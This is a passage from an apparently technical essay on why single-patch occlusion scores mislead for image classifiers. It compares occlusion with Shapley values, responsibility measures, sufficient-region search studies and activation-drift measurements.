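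In the Shapley calculation, A contributes 0.85 if it appears before B and nothing if it appears after. A comes before B in three of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 0.425, and so is B's. C contributes 0.05 in every order. The three values add up to 0.90, the difference in score between the whole picture and the blank one.

Interactions explain the gap between the two methods. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, define the interaction of two features as their joint contribution minus their individual contributions. On an otherwise blank picture, A adds 0.85, B adds 0.85, and the two together also add 0.85, so their interaction is 0.85 − 0.85 − 0.85 = −0.85. A negative interaction means redundancy and a positive one means synergy. The confidence for the whole picture then breaks down as

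0.95 = 0.05 (blank picture) + 0.85 (A) + 0.85 (B) + 0.05 (C) − 0.85 (A with B).

A patch's occlusion score is the sum of every term that involves it, which for A is 0.85 − 0.85 = 0. The Shapley value splits each shared term equally among the patches involved, so A gets 0.85 − 0.425 = 0.425. Occlusion subtracts the whole overlap from both A's score and B's. Synergy causes the opposite error. If two patches support the label only together, occlusion credits each with the full effect, so the scores add up to twice the actual effect.

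#### What cumulative deletion reveals

A deletion curve includes a picture with both A and B missing, so it can reveal the mistake. The areas below use the trapezoid rule, which counts the starting picture as well as the three steps. Using the simple averages given earlier would lower every deletion area by 0.15 and raise every insertion area by 0.15, so the comparisons would not change.

| Order of importance | Confidence as patches disappear | Deletion area | Confidence as patches return | Insertion area |
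| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, A, B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.52 |
| A, B, C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A, C, B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.78 |

The occlusion order C, A, B does much worse than A, B, C on both measures. The order A, C, B has the worst deletion area in the table but the best insertion area. Once A is visible, C adds 0.05 and B adds nothing, so inserting B last improves the insertion area. Removing B early improves the deletion area, because the confidence drops sharply only when both A and B are gone. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives 0.25 for A, B, C, 0 for A, C, B and −0.25 for C, A, B, so a tester who weights the two equally would choose A, B, C.

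Rescoring the remaining patches after each deletion does not help here. Only C scores above zero in the first round, so the tester removes it. A and B then tie at zero, and the tester removes one of them at random. The deletion order is C, A, B or C, B, A, with the same poor deletion area of 0.77.

Hiding patches in pairs would reveal this overlap. A 196-patch grid has 19,110 pairs, so testing them all takes a lot of computation but is feasible. But if three patches are interchangeable, hiding any two still has no effect, so the test would have to hide triples, and there are about 1.24 million of those. An exact Shapley calculation would need the model's output for every combination of visible patches, and there are 2¹⁹⁶ (about 10⁵⁹) combinations.

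Testers therefore sample random orders. Each order takes about 196 forward passes, one for each patch revealed. In the three-patch example, A contributes either 0.85 or 0 with equal probability, so averaging over 100 orders estimates its value of 0.425 with a standard error of about 0.04, which is accurate enough to put A well above C. Sampling 100 orders on a 196-patch grid would take about 19,600 passes, roughly as many as testing all the pairs, but sampling works for any number of duplicates. If there are many duplicates, though, each has a small Shapley value, and the tester needs more samples to distinguish it from zero.

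### Redundancy and the flat end of the confidence scale

An occlusion score can also be low because confidence flattens near one, even when the evidence isn't redundant. The following invented example has two classes and two patches with equal effects. The lead is the goldfinch logit minus the rival class's logit.

| Picture or score | Redundant patches: lead | Redundant patches: confidence | Additive patches: lead | Additive patches: confidence |
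| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both patches visible | 4 | 0.982 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| One patch visible | 4 | 0.982 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Neither patch visible | −2 | 0.119 | −2 | 0.119 |
| Occlusion score of each patch | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.018 |

Each additive patch raises the logit lead by 6, whether or not the other is visible. But occluding either one lowers the confidence by only 0.018, so by that measure they look almost as dispensable as the redundant pair. Shapley values computed from the confidence barely differ between the cases, at about 0.43 for each redundant patch and 0.44 for each additive one. Computed from the lead, they are 3 for each redundant patch and 6 for each additive one.

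A tester can check for this problem by recording the lead, or the log-odds, from the same forward passes. In the three-patch example, switching to log-odds raises C's occlusion score from 0.05 to about 0.75 but leaves A and B at zero. The confidence is identical with and without A, so no rescaling of the output can raise A's score above zero. To detect the effect of A and B, the tester has to hide them together, which lowers the log-odds by about 5.1.

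Some Shapley methods avoid the softmax. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), for example, uses the class logit as the payoff. This removes only the flattening that happens after the logits. A ceiling inside the network, which Shrikumar and colleagues called "saturation", can still make two inputs redundant before the network computes any logit.

### Statistical independence does not prevent the problem

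Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single combination of patches. They state that it is unbiased when the features outside the patch are independent of those inside it, and biased otherwise. A two-patch example refutes this claim if the target is the Shapley value.

Suppose two patches each contain a marking in half of all pictures, independently of each other. The classifier outputs 1 if either marking is present and 0 if neither is. With an empty fill, each patch in a picture with both markings has an occlusion score of 0 but a Shapley value of 0.5.

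Filling each hidden patch with random draws from other pictures reduces the gap between the Shapley value and the occlusion score but does not eliminate it. With both patches unknown, the average output is 0.75, because three-quarters of random pictures have at least one marking. Revealing either patch first raises the average to 1, and then revealing the other adds nothing. Each patch therefore has a Shapley value of (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125 and an occlusion score of 0.

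Redundancy in this example comes from how the classifier combines the markings. It can apply an either-or rule even if the markings occur independently in the data. The two scores agree if the classifier adds up separate contributions, as in the simple case that Moehle and colleagues describe, or if the interactions happen to cancel. With a fixed grey fill, neither calculation uses correlations in the dataset, because both scores depend only on the outputs for one picture and its masked versions.

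Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways of averaging over missing features. The interventional value draws replacements without regard to the visible features, while the conditional value draws only replacements that fit them. The two values agree when the features are independent. Fumagalli and colleagues prove the same result and add that filling in the average value is also equivalent if the function is multilinear, meaning linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. The either-or rule can be written as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is multilinear, so all three ways of removing a patch agree in this example, but occlusion still gives 0 where the Shapley value is 0.125.

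The claim is therefore correct if it means that, with independent features, random replacements give an unbiased estimate of the average effect of not knowing one patch while knowing all the others. That average is a different quantity from the Shapley value, and redundancy can make it zero.

### Correlation between features

Correlation between features can produce a score of zero even when the function has no interactions. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, studied this in regression using LOCO ("leave out covariates"), which compares the error of the best prediction from all the features with the error of the best prediction from all but one. LOCO describes a feature's importance across a population, whereas an occlusion score describes one picture and one fixed classifier.

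For a linear function in which feature X₁ has coefficient β₁, they show that

LOCO(X₁) = β₁² × E[(X₁ − prediction of X₁ from the other features)²].

The first factor measures how strongly the function depends on X₁, and the second measures how much of X₁ the other features fail to predict. If they predict X₁ perfectly, LOCO is zero however large β₁ is. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion.

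Redundancy also distorts Shapley values, though differently. Suppose d features are exact copies of one another and the function uses only X₁. LOCO gives X₁ a score of zero, while its Shapley value is β₁²/d, which approaches zero as the number of copies grows. Now suppose the function uses every feature except X₁. LOCO again gives X₁ zero, but its Shapley value can be large because X₁ predicts the outcome well when its copies are missing.

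The fill determines whether an image test has this problem. Take a linear classifier that adds a contribution from the goldfinch's red face to one from its yellow wing bar. The two markings usually appear together in photographs. A grey square over the wing removes the bar's whole contribution, regardless of this correlation. A generative fill that uses the visible face to infer the species might paint the yellow bar back in, which would leave the wing with a score close to zero. Prediction difference analysis has a similar effect over short distances.

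Verdinelli and Wasserman tried corrections that estimate the importance a feature would have if it were independent of the others, but these introduce other estimation errors, especially where data are sparse. They recommend a slightly modified LOCO that divides by the second factor in the formula, which recovers β₁² in the linear case unless the other features predict X₁ perfectly. This division cannot correct the low scores of A and B in the three-patch example, because the overlap there is part of the classifier's own function.

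### The case for a score of zero

There is a good argument that the zero scores for A and B are correct. The classifier is equally confident with or without A, so A is unnecessary in that picture. Verdinelli and Wasserman make the same point about LOCO. If another feature duplicates X₁, dropping X₁ does not reduce accuracy, so they say that zero "is correct". They worry that users will misread the zero as evidence that the function does not depend on X₁.

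Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, go further and treat a redundant feature's positive Shapley value as the problem. They distinguish attribution, which measures how much a feature contributes, from selection, which determines whether a feature is redundant once all the others are known. In one of their examples, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ directly influences the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add nothing to the prediction, yet their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X₃. Selecting every feature with a positive value would therefore include two redundant ones.

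MinShap replaces the average in the Shapley value with the minimum, so a feature scores above zero only if it contributes in every context. The MinShap paper proves that a minimum of zero is equivalent to redundancy given all the other features, provided that a feature that adds nothing in one context still adds nothing after more features become available. The three-patch example satisfies this condition, and MinShap gives A and B scores of 0 and C a score of 0.05, the same as occlusion.

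Those scores are correct for each patch separately but work badly as a selection rule. Keeping only the patches that score above zero leaves C alone, which gives a confidence of 0.10. The smallest sets that preserve the full 0.95 are A with C and B with C. Zheng and Raskutti's feature-by-feature selection assumes there is only one smallest set, which is false when patches are interchangeable. Their chain example satisfies the assumption because X₃ alone is the unique smallest set.

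A's score of zero means that removing A doesn't change the classifier's output if B stays, and B's zero means the same for removing B if A stays. Removing both may still change the output. A ranking loses these conditions because it reduces each patch to a single number, so a reader who sees A and B at the bottom will probably assume they are as irrelevant as a patch of background. The zeros correctly measure the effect of removing one patch, but they don't justify discarding all low-scoring patches or concluding that the classifier ignored A and B.

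#### Objections to Shapley values as the standard

If the occlusion ranking disagrees with the Shapley ranking, that makes it a mistake only if the Shapley value is the right target, which Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt. The Shapley value depends on how a model performs with every subset of the features, and they question why we should care about most of these subsets, since they give poor predictions. A similar concern for images is that the Shapley value relies heavily on the classifier's outputs for mostly hidden images, which are unlike its training images. Verdinelli and Wasserman also question the requirement that importance scores add up to a fixed total, since the contributions of interacting features may not be separable.

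Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set, which is a set of features that guarantees the prediction but would not if any feature were dropped. In one of their examples, a classifier with three yes-or-no features outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1, and x₃ when x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), x₁ and x₂ fix the output at 0, so x₃ is irrelevant. Averaging over all possible values of the missing features still gives x₃ a Shapley value of 1/8, although its leave-one-out score is zero.

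Shapley values can also rank features in the wrong order. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a classifier and an input for which an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. The proof uses logical functions constructed for the purpose, so it does not show how often this happens in trained image classifiers.

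These objections don't justify the occlusion ranking in the three-patch example. If any confidence above 0.5 counts as keeping the label, the irreducible sufficient sets are A alone and B alone, so A and B are relevant and C is not. Relevance and the Shapley value therefore both rank A and B above C, although C's Shapley value is nonzero.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, show how to credit causes that are individually unnecessary. In their main example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, so by a simple test of necessity, none of them is a cause. But if five of them had voted for the other candidate, the score would have been 6–5, and each of the winner's six remaining votes would have been decisive.

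They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6, compared with 1 for each winning voter in a 6–5 election. The responsibilities in the 11–0 election add up to 11/6, so they are not shares of a total, unlike the voters' Shapley values, which would be 1/11 each and add up to 1.

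*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) adapts the definition to masked images. To find a region's responsibility, the tester looks for a witness, which is a set of other regions that meets two conditions. Masking all or part of the witness must leave the predicted class unchanged, and masking the whole witness together with the region must change it. The size of the smallest witness is k.

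With a class cut-off at 0.5, the three patches get these scores:

- A: masking B leaves the confidence at 0.95, and masking A as well lowers it to 0.10. The smallest witness has one patch, so A's responsibility is 1/2.
- B: the same argument with A as the witness gives 1/2.
- C: masking C together with either A or B leaves the confidence at 0.90. Masking both A and B changes the class before C is involved, so that set is not a valid witness. C's responsibility is 0.

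This reverses the occlusion ranking, but the result depends on the cut-off. Suppose the system acts on a label only when the confidence is above 0.92. Hiding C alone then lowers the confidence by 0.05, which is enough to change the outcome. C now has a responsibility of 1 and ranks first again, while A and B stay at 1/2. A Shapley value computed from the confidence needs no cut-off.

Computing responsibility exactly requires a search through combinations of masked regions. Chockler and colleagues therefore divide the picture into four large regions, test combinations of them, and subdivide only the regions that have some responsibility. They repeat this with several random partitions and average the results. They assume that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible regions. They say this held in their experiments but can fail in theory.

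Another version of responsibility uses the size of a sufficient set instead of the size of a witness. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) describes it in ReX, a tool that explains image classifiers. A part that is sufficient alone gets 1, and if the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each of them gets 1/5. A and B therefore each get 1, not 1/2. The scores are reversed for a classifier that needs both of two patches. Chockler and Halpern's definition gives each patch 1 because losing either one changes the prediction, while the ReX rule gives each 1/2 because neither is enough alone.

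Responsibility also depends on the causal model. Chockler and Halpern show this with a preemption case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's reaches it first. If the model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the two throws are symmetric and both are causes. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle gives Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0.

Masking tests cannot distinguish the capped-sum classifier from the head-first classifier, so they give the wing a responsibility of 1/2 in both. If the causal model includes the wing's signal inside the network, the wing's responsibility is still 1/2 in the capped-sum classifier but 0 in the head-first classifier.

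## Search experiments: how many separate regions can carry one prediction

In the three-patch example, A and B were interchangeable by construction. To learn how often real photographs contain such duplicates, researchers search them for small regions that each support the classifier's answer when the rest of the photograph is hidden. If two such regions have no patch in common, the photograph contains redundant evidence for that classifier, at least with the fill used in the search.

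If restoring more of the picture never lowers the confidence, two separate sufficient regions protect the prediction from the loss of any single patch, as the goldfinch's head and wing did. For example, if each region alone keeps the confidence at 90% or more of its original value, hiding any one patch can lower it by at most a tenth.

Real classifiers do not always meet that condition. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels was enough for the classifier to answer "ladybug", but adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both figures) changed the answer to "eft", a young newt.

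### Searching a seven-by-seven grid

A research group at Oregon State University came across the problem while building heat maps. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), which covers several years of the group's work, describes images, such as one of a school bus, in which a small patch was enough for the classifier to identify the object, yet removing that patch did not reduce the classifier's confidence. The group then set out to count such cases.

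Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each picture into a 7 × 7 grid and tested VGG on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They called a set of patches a minimal sufficient explanation if it kept the confidence at 90% or more of the original and no smaller part of it did. A grid of 49 patches has about 560 trillion subsets, so they used a beam search, which follows only a few promising candidates at a time:

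1. Take a heat map of the picture and start with its w highest-scoring patches, each as a region of its own.
2. Try to extend each region by one patch, using the 15 highest-scoring patches that it lacks.
3. Run the classifier on every candidate with the other patches hidden, and keep the w candidates with the highest confidence.
4. Repeat until the regions reach the 90% threshold.

About 80% of the pictures had a sufficient region of at most 10 patches, or a fifth of the area. The rest needed between 11 patches and the whole picture. The top 10 patches from two existing heat-map methods were sufficient in only about half of the pictures. Shitole and colleagues also show three different regions of a goldfinch picture, each of which is enough for the classifier to predict "goldfinch" with confidence.

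#### How many regions per picture

The number of separate regions matters more for occlusion than their size, and here the paper's figures conflict. The first two columns of numbers below come from one of its tables and the last three from another:

| Search and permitted overlap | Mean number of regions | Most common number | Pictures with one | Pictures with two | Pictures with three to five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
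| Width 3, no shared patch | 1.72 | 1 | 84% | 11% | 2% |
| Width 15, no shared patch | 1.87 | 2 | 79% | 15% | 3% |
| Width 15, one shared patch | 4.51 | 3 | 59% | 16% | 15% |

If 79% of pictures have exactly one region, the most common number can't be two. The percentages in that row imply a mean of about 1.2. The remaining 3% of pictures would need more than 20 separate regions each to raise the mean to 1.87, and the paper's variance of 1.01 is far too small for that. Shitole and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their description of the search doesn't explain it either, because it limits a beam of width 3 to three regions, while the mean they report for that width with one shared patch is 4.18.

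The percentages are probably more reliable. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* states that about 30% of images have more than one region if one patch may overlap, which matches the 31% in the last row. (It also gives the number of images as 5,000, while the original paper gives 50,000.) Without overlap, about 18% of images have two or more regions. The abstract's broader claim that many images have several explanations is consistent with these percentages, but "about two per image" is not.

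The 18% figure is more likely to understate than overstate how often redundancy affects occlusion. The search isn't exhaustive, and widening the beam from 3 to 15 raised the share of pictures with at least two separate regions from 13% to 18%. Redundancy also doesn't require separate regions. If any two of a bird's head, wing and tail are enough to identify it, no single part is necessary, but the three sufficient pairs overlap, so a count of separate regions finds only one. Kelly and Chockler prove that, for monotonic classifiers, every necessary region overlaps every sufficient one. Deleting a single patch can therefore change the prediction only if that patch belongs to every sufficient region. Neither table gives the share of pictures in which no patch belongs to every sufficient region, which would be the most useful number for judging occlusion.

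The grid and the fill affect the counts too. Each cell covers about 32 × 32 pixels of a 224-pixel picture, so two pieces of evidence inside one cell count as one. The masks' soft edges let a little of each neighbouring cell through, so adjacent regions may not be entirely separate. The main experiments filled hidden patches with black. When a further test used a blurred fill instead, smaller regions passed the threshold, and Shitole and colleagues suspect that the sharp edges of the black fill had lowered the confidence.

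#### Showing the alternatives to people

Shitole and colleagues drew structured attention graphs because a heat map can't show that two regions are alternatives. Each graph starts with up to three sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. It then branches into copies of each region with one more patch removed, each labelled with the classifier's confidence. A branch ends when the confidence drops below 40%.

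The graphs can also show where regions add to each other's evidence instead of duplicating it. VGG labelled one seaside picture "shopping cart" because of a fence. The fence alone gave a confidence of 52%, and adding its reflection raised this to more than 83%, but the reflection alone was not enough.

Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 60 students in three groups. Each student saw ten pictures, each with two partly hidden versions, and picked the version they thought the classifier would score higher. They answered first without any explanation and then with either a graph or one of two kinds of heat map. Students with graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for those with heat maps. Guessing would average 5. Shitole and colleagues later reported the improvement from graphs as 57% to 86%.

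According to the later account, the task used pictures with multiple explanations. A single heat map leaves out the most on such pictures, so the gain may be smaller on ordinary ones. Reading the graphs took 70% longer. An earlier version, which did not highlight the parts of the graph that matched each question, reached only 66%.

### Disjunctive and compositional networks

Deleting a patch can leave two networks' predictions unchanged for different reasons. One network may have several small regions that are each enough for the prediction, though a region is no longer enough if it loses a patch. The other may add up weak evidence from many patches, so each deletion weakens the prediction only slightly. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) call the first kind of network disjunctive and the second compositional.

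To tell compositional networks from disjunctive ones, the researchers ran the same search on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with a beam width of 5 and a blurred fill. They then deleted patches one at a time from each sufficient region until the confidence fell below half its value for the full picture. They counted the partial regions, or sub-explanations, that kept the confidence above several cut-offs. A compositional network should have many partial regions that still give fairly high confidence, and a disjunctive one should have few.

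The table shows averages over three training runs of each network. ResNet50-A2 is a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe. Swin-T and DeiT-S are vision transformers. The distilled DeiT-S learned partly by imitating a convolutional network.

| Network | Sufficient regions per picture | Patches per region | Partial regions above 70% of full confidence | Partial regions above 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
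| ResNet50-A2 | 9.10 | 5.99 | 85 | 214 |
| Swin-T | 8.51 | 8.20 | 840 | 6,349 |
| DeiT-S | 7.72 | 8.01 | 486 | 3,731 |
| Distilled DeiT-S | 10.55 | 5.72 | 130 | 432 |

These region counts are much higher than those of Shitole and colleagues because the regions can overlap. Nine separate regions of six patches each would need 54 patches, but the grid has only 49. In one of Jiang and colleagues' plots, regions can share up to half of their patches.

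Region size explains part of the gap in the last two columns. A region of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, about four times the 62 in a region of six. But Swin-T has about thirty times as many partial regions above 50% as ResNet50-A2. A few pictures with very large regions could account for some of the remaining difference.

The counts also depend on the fill. For the published versions of the networks, changing the fill from blur to grey cut Swin-T's count from 7,268 to 1,374 and ResNet50's from 297 to 234. This reduced Swin-T's count from about 24 times ResNet50's to about 6 times.

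Attention was not the main cause. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, had 5,360 partial regions above 50%. Jiang and colleagues retrained it with smaller filters, which reduced the count to 3,090. When they also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales activations across channels, with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately, the count dropped to 673. The same replacement in a version of Swin-T reduced its count from 4,276 to 943. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few very active channels dominate the prediction, and their measurements of the last block's activations fit this explanation.

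#### Which networks single-patch deletion should mislead most

Redundancy should distort single-patch rankings most in disjunctive networks, where another region can support the prediction when one region loses a patch. In a compositional network, deleting a patch is more likely to lower confidence, so a small score is more likely to mean that the patch contributes little. If this is right, ResNet50-A2 and the distilled DeiT-S should give misleading scores of zero more often than Swin-T and the ordinary DeiT-S.

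This is a prediction from the counts, since Jiang and colleagues did not test single-patch deletion. It also depends on whether the sufficient regions share a patch, which we can't tell from the counts. If all nine regions in a picture include the bird's eye, hiding the eye could make all nine insufficient. The differences between networks are also averages. Jiang and colleagues point out that any of the networks can behave either way on a particular picture, and that on many pictures they all rely on similar features.

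### Robustness to missing patches

An older result seems to contradict that prediction. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer and colleagues (2021) randomly removed half the regions of ImageNet pictures. According to Jiang and colleagues, DeiT-S, a transformer, kept an accuracy of 70%, while ResNet50, a convolutional network, fell to 0.1%. If convolutional networks have more separate routes to an answer, we might expect them to cope better than transformers.

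Random removal is especially hard on a disjunctive network, however, because it damages all its sufficient regions at once. If each patch has a 50% chance of being removed, a region of six patches survives whole one time in 64. Even with eight separate regions of six patches, which would fill 48 of the 49 cells, at least one would survive intact only about 12% of the time. A compositional network can use whatever patches remain. DeiT-S's tolerance for random loss is therefore consistent with evidence spread thinly over many patches, and doesn't suggest that DeiT-S has several self-contained regions. The original ResNet50 is also less representative of convolutional networks than ResNet50-A2. Jiang and colleagues found about 6.8 sufficient regions per picture for the original, and between 9.5 and 11 for three versions with modern training.

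A network that withstands the loss of half its patches will usually withstand the loss of one, so occlusion scores are likely to be small for transformers too. Hiding larger areas should gradually lower a transformer's confidence, whereas a disjunctive network's confidence may hardly change until the last region that can support the prediction is hidden.

### Smaller sets of pixels

Newer measurements hide much more than half of the picture, though they choose carefully what to keep. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 classifiers from five families. ReX ranks the pixels by an approximate degree of responsibility, then restores them in that order to a blank picture until the original top class returns. Because it adds pixels instead of grid cells, its sets can be smaller than those from a 7 × 7 grid. The table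 gives the range of average sizes within each family on 500 ImageNet validation pictures:

| Family | Networks tested | Average share of the picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional) | 3 | 5.0–8.1% |
| EVA (large vision transformers) | 3 | 5.4–7.0% |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 3 | 9.9–15.6% |
| ResNet-152 (convolutional) | 3 | 13.4–14.4% |
| Inception (older convolutional) | 3 | 23.0–25.0% |

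Kelly and colleagues worry that the very small sets may indicate overfitting in the largest networks. A small set leaves more of the picture where a second set could exist, but its size alone doesn't show that one does. ReX can return several sets for one picture, as the paper shows with a peacock, but the comparison used only the highest-ranked set for each picture and so didn't count alternatives.

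Different networks can rely on different parts of a picture as sufficient evidence. For a picture of a seashell, ResNet-152 needed only a few pixels from a part of the shell that the other networks' sufficient sets left out. Across the best network from each family, the average overlap between sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 on the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Some of this low overlap is due to unequal sizes, since a set covering 5.4% of a picture can score at most about 0.38 against one covering 23%, even if it lies entirely inside the larger set. If two networks rely on different parts of the shell, the picture contains two clues, but each network may be able to use only one.

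#### What counts as sufficient

Kelly and colleagues object to the 90% rule in structured attention graphs. The rule compares a region's confidence with the original confidence, so if the original is low, a region can pass even when its top class is wrong. At the 90% setting, this can happen only when the original confidence is below about 0.56. Above that, a passing region's confidence exceeds one half, so no other class can score higher.

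ReX's rule has the opposite weakness, since the right class can win with almost no confidence. For a picture that ResNet50 labelled "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, Kelly and Chockler report a sufficient set with a confidence of 0.04, which can be enough to rank first among a thousand classes. A tester who cares about confidence would be unlikely to accept such a set as a substitute for the picture, so ReX's small set sizes and the 80% figure from the grid search measure different things.

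Kelly and Chockler address this with stricter definitions. A complete explanation is a set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary, with no smaller part that is both. A 1-complete explanation must also reproduce the original confidence. Their algorithm takes the pixels in order of responsibility, adding each one to a blank picture and removing it from the original, until the chosen pixels are both sufficient and necessary. It then adds what they call adjustment pixels to match the confidence.

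Across three networks and three collections of pictures, the sufficient sets covered about 4% of the picture on average and the 1-complete sets about 53%. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, likewise report average sufficient sets of 3% to 5%. The gap between 4% and 53% comes partly from having to destroy every alternative and partly from having to match the confidence, so not all of it is redundancy. For the washbasin, the complete set reached a confidence of 0.757, higher than the original picture's, so the algorithm had to add pixels that lowered it, and the final set covered 82% of the picture.

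Redundant evidence in a picture can also make a perfect ranking look worse, because it raises the deletion area. For the capped-sum classifier, even the best order had a deletion area of 0.33, whereas the area would have been 0 if only the head had mattered. This supports at least part of Chockler and colleagues' argument that a low deletion area reflects how a model handles certain types of picture more than how good the explanation is.

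### Sufficient alone, but used in the full picture?

A region that supports the answer on a mostly blank picture may have played no part in the answer for the full one. A search would find the same two sufficient regions, the head and the wing, in the capped-sum and head-first classifiers, although only the capped sum adds the wing's signal when the head is visible. The 18% of pictures with two or more separate regions is thus an estimate of how often VGG has alternatives available. The search can't show how often VGG draws on more than one of them in a single forward pass, because it records outputs only for mostly hidden pictures, where a network may treat a patch differently than in the full picture. Kelly and colleagues do not claim that a minimal set is the only information relevant to the classifier.

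Pixels can also affect the answer without belonging to a minimal sufficient region. The adjustment pixels in the washbasin picture changed the confidence from about 0.75 to 0.6. In the three-patch example, C raises the confidence by 0.05, but a search with a 90% threshold would leave it out because A or B alone already gives 0.90 of the full 0.95.

A sufficient region can still be a useful lead. When the Oregon State group examined a classifier that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays, a heat map pointed to printed characters in the corner of some images. The classifier still gave the diagnosis when only the character was sharp and the chest was blurred, which showed that the character was sufficient. Stronger evidence that the characters had mattered came later, when removing them from the data significantly improved classifiers' performance on new cases. But that improvement reflects what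 the classifiers had learned from the whole dataset. For a single X-ray, the character and the lungs could each have been sufficient, and finding out which of them contributed would require measurements inside the network while it processed the full image.

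## Measurements of internal activations when the prediction holds

An experimenter with access to a network's activations can run a picture twice, once whole and once with a patch hidden, and compare the activations as well as the confidence. Representation drift is the distance between the two sets of activations. If hiding the goldfinch's wing leaves the confidence at 0.97 but changes the activations a lot, occlusion may have ranked the wing's importance too low. To find out, the experimenter needs to know why the confidence held and how much the activations would have changed if the hidden patch had been irrelevant.

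### Many internal states, one confidence

A logit is a weighted sum of the final activations, so changes at right angles to the goldfinch weights do not affect the goldfinch logit. The class token in the base vision transformer has 768 numbers. Fixing the goldfinch confidence puts one condition on them, so the class token can still change in 767 directions.

A single attention step is enough to show this. Suppose a token attends to four patches. A and B are the bird's head and wing, and C and D are background. The attention weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the patches' value vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The output is 0.4 × (1, 1) + 0.4 × (1, −1) = (0.8, 0). Let the goldfinch logit be ten times the output's first coordinate, and the only rival class's logit be zero.

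| Patches removed | Output of the attention step | Cosine similarity to the original | Goldfinch logit | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0.80, 0) | 1 | 8.00 | 0.9997 |
| A | (0.67, −0.67) | 0.71 | 6.67 | 0.9987 |
| B | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.71 | 6.67 | 0.9987 |
| C | (0.89, 0) | 1 | 8.89 | 0.9999 |
| A and B | (0, 0) | undefined | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing A would by itself halve the first coordinate to 0.4 and reduce the logit to 4. But attention weights must sum to one, so the attention step divides the remaining weights by 0.6, which raises the first coordinate to 0.67. The logit therefore falls by 1.33 instead of 4, and confidence changes little because it is at the flat end of its scale. The output, however, rotates by 45 degrees. About 96% of the squared change is in the second coordinate, which does not affect the logit.

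In a real transformer, removing a token rescales the other weights exactly in the first layer, but in later layers the remaining tokens have changed, so their weights change too. The network also adds the attention output to what the token already contained, which can make the turn much smaller. If the tester paints over A instead of removing it, the filled token may keep some or all of its weight. With a weight of 0.4 and a value of (0, 0), it would leave an output of (0.4, −0.4), a logit of 4 and a confidence of 0.982.

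Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, show that real image classifiers can also keep the same prediction when their activations change, and that how much change is possible depends on the picture. They added random noise to the activations after every layer of a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on ten classes, without changing the picture or the weights. For a typical picture of a horse, "horse" was still the most frequent prediction over repeated runs at a noise level of 0.2. For an unusual horse, the predictions began to shift to "bird" or "airplane" under weaker noise.

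Random noise doesn't imitate a hidden patch, though. Ren and colleagues point out that altering the input can produce only the activation changes that earlier layers pass on, which are a small part of all possible changes. A 16-by-16-pixel colour patch contains 768 numbers, while one layer of the base vision transformer holds 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, about 151,000 in all. Refilling that patch can therefore reach at most a 768-dimensional set of the layer's possible states. A network might withstand random noise but not the change that a missing wing produces, or the reverse.

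Confidence can also hold steady because an early change in activations disappears later in the network. In the capped-sum classifier, hiding the wing halves the sum but leaves the capped value unchanged, so an experimenter who recorded only the capped value would find no drift. Drift can therefore be zero at one layer even when the patch contributed to an earlier step.

### Compensation by later layers

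The cap is fixed arithmetic, but researchers have found what looks like a more active process in language models. When they disable one part of the network, later parts change what they contribute, and the output changes less than expected.

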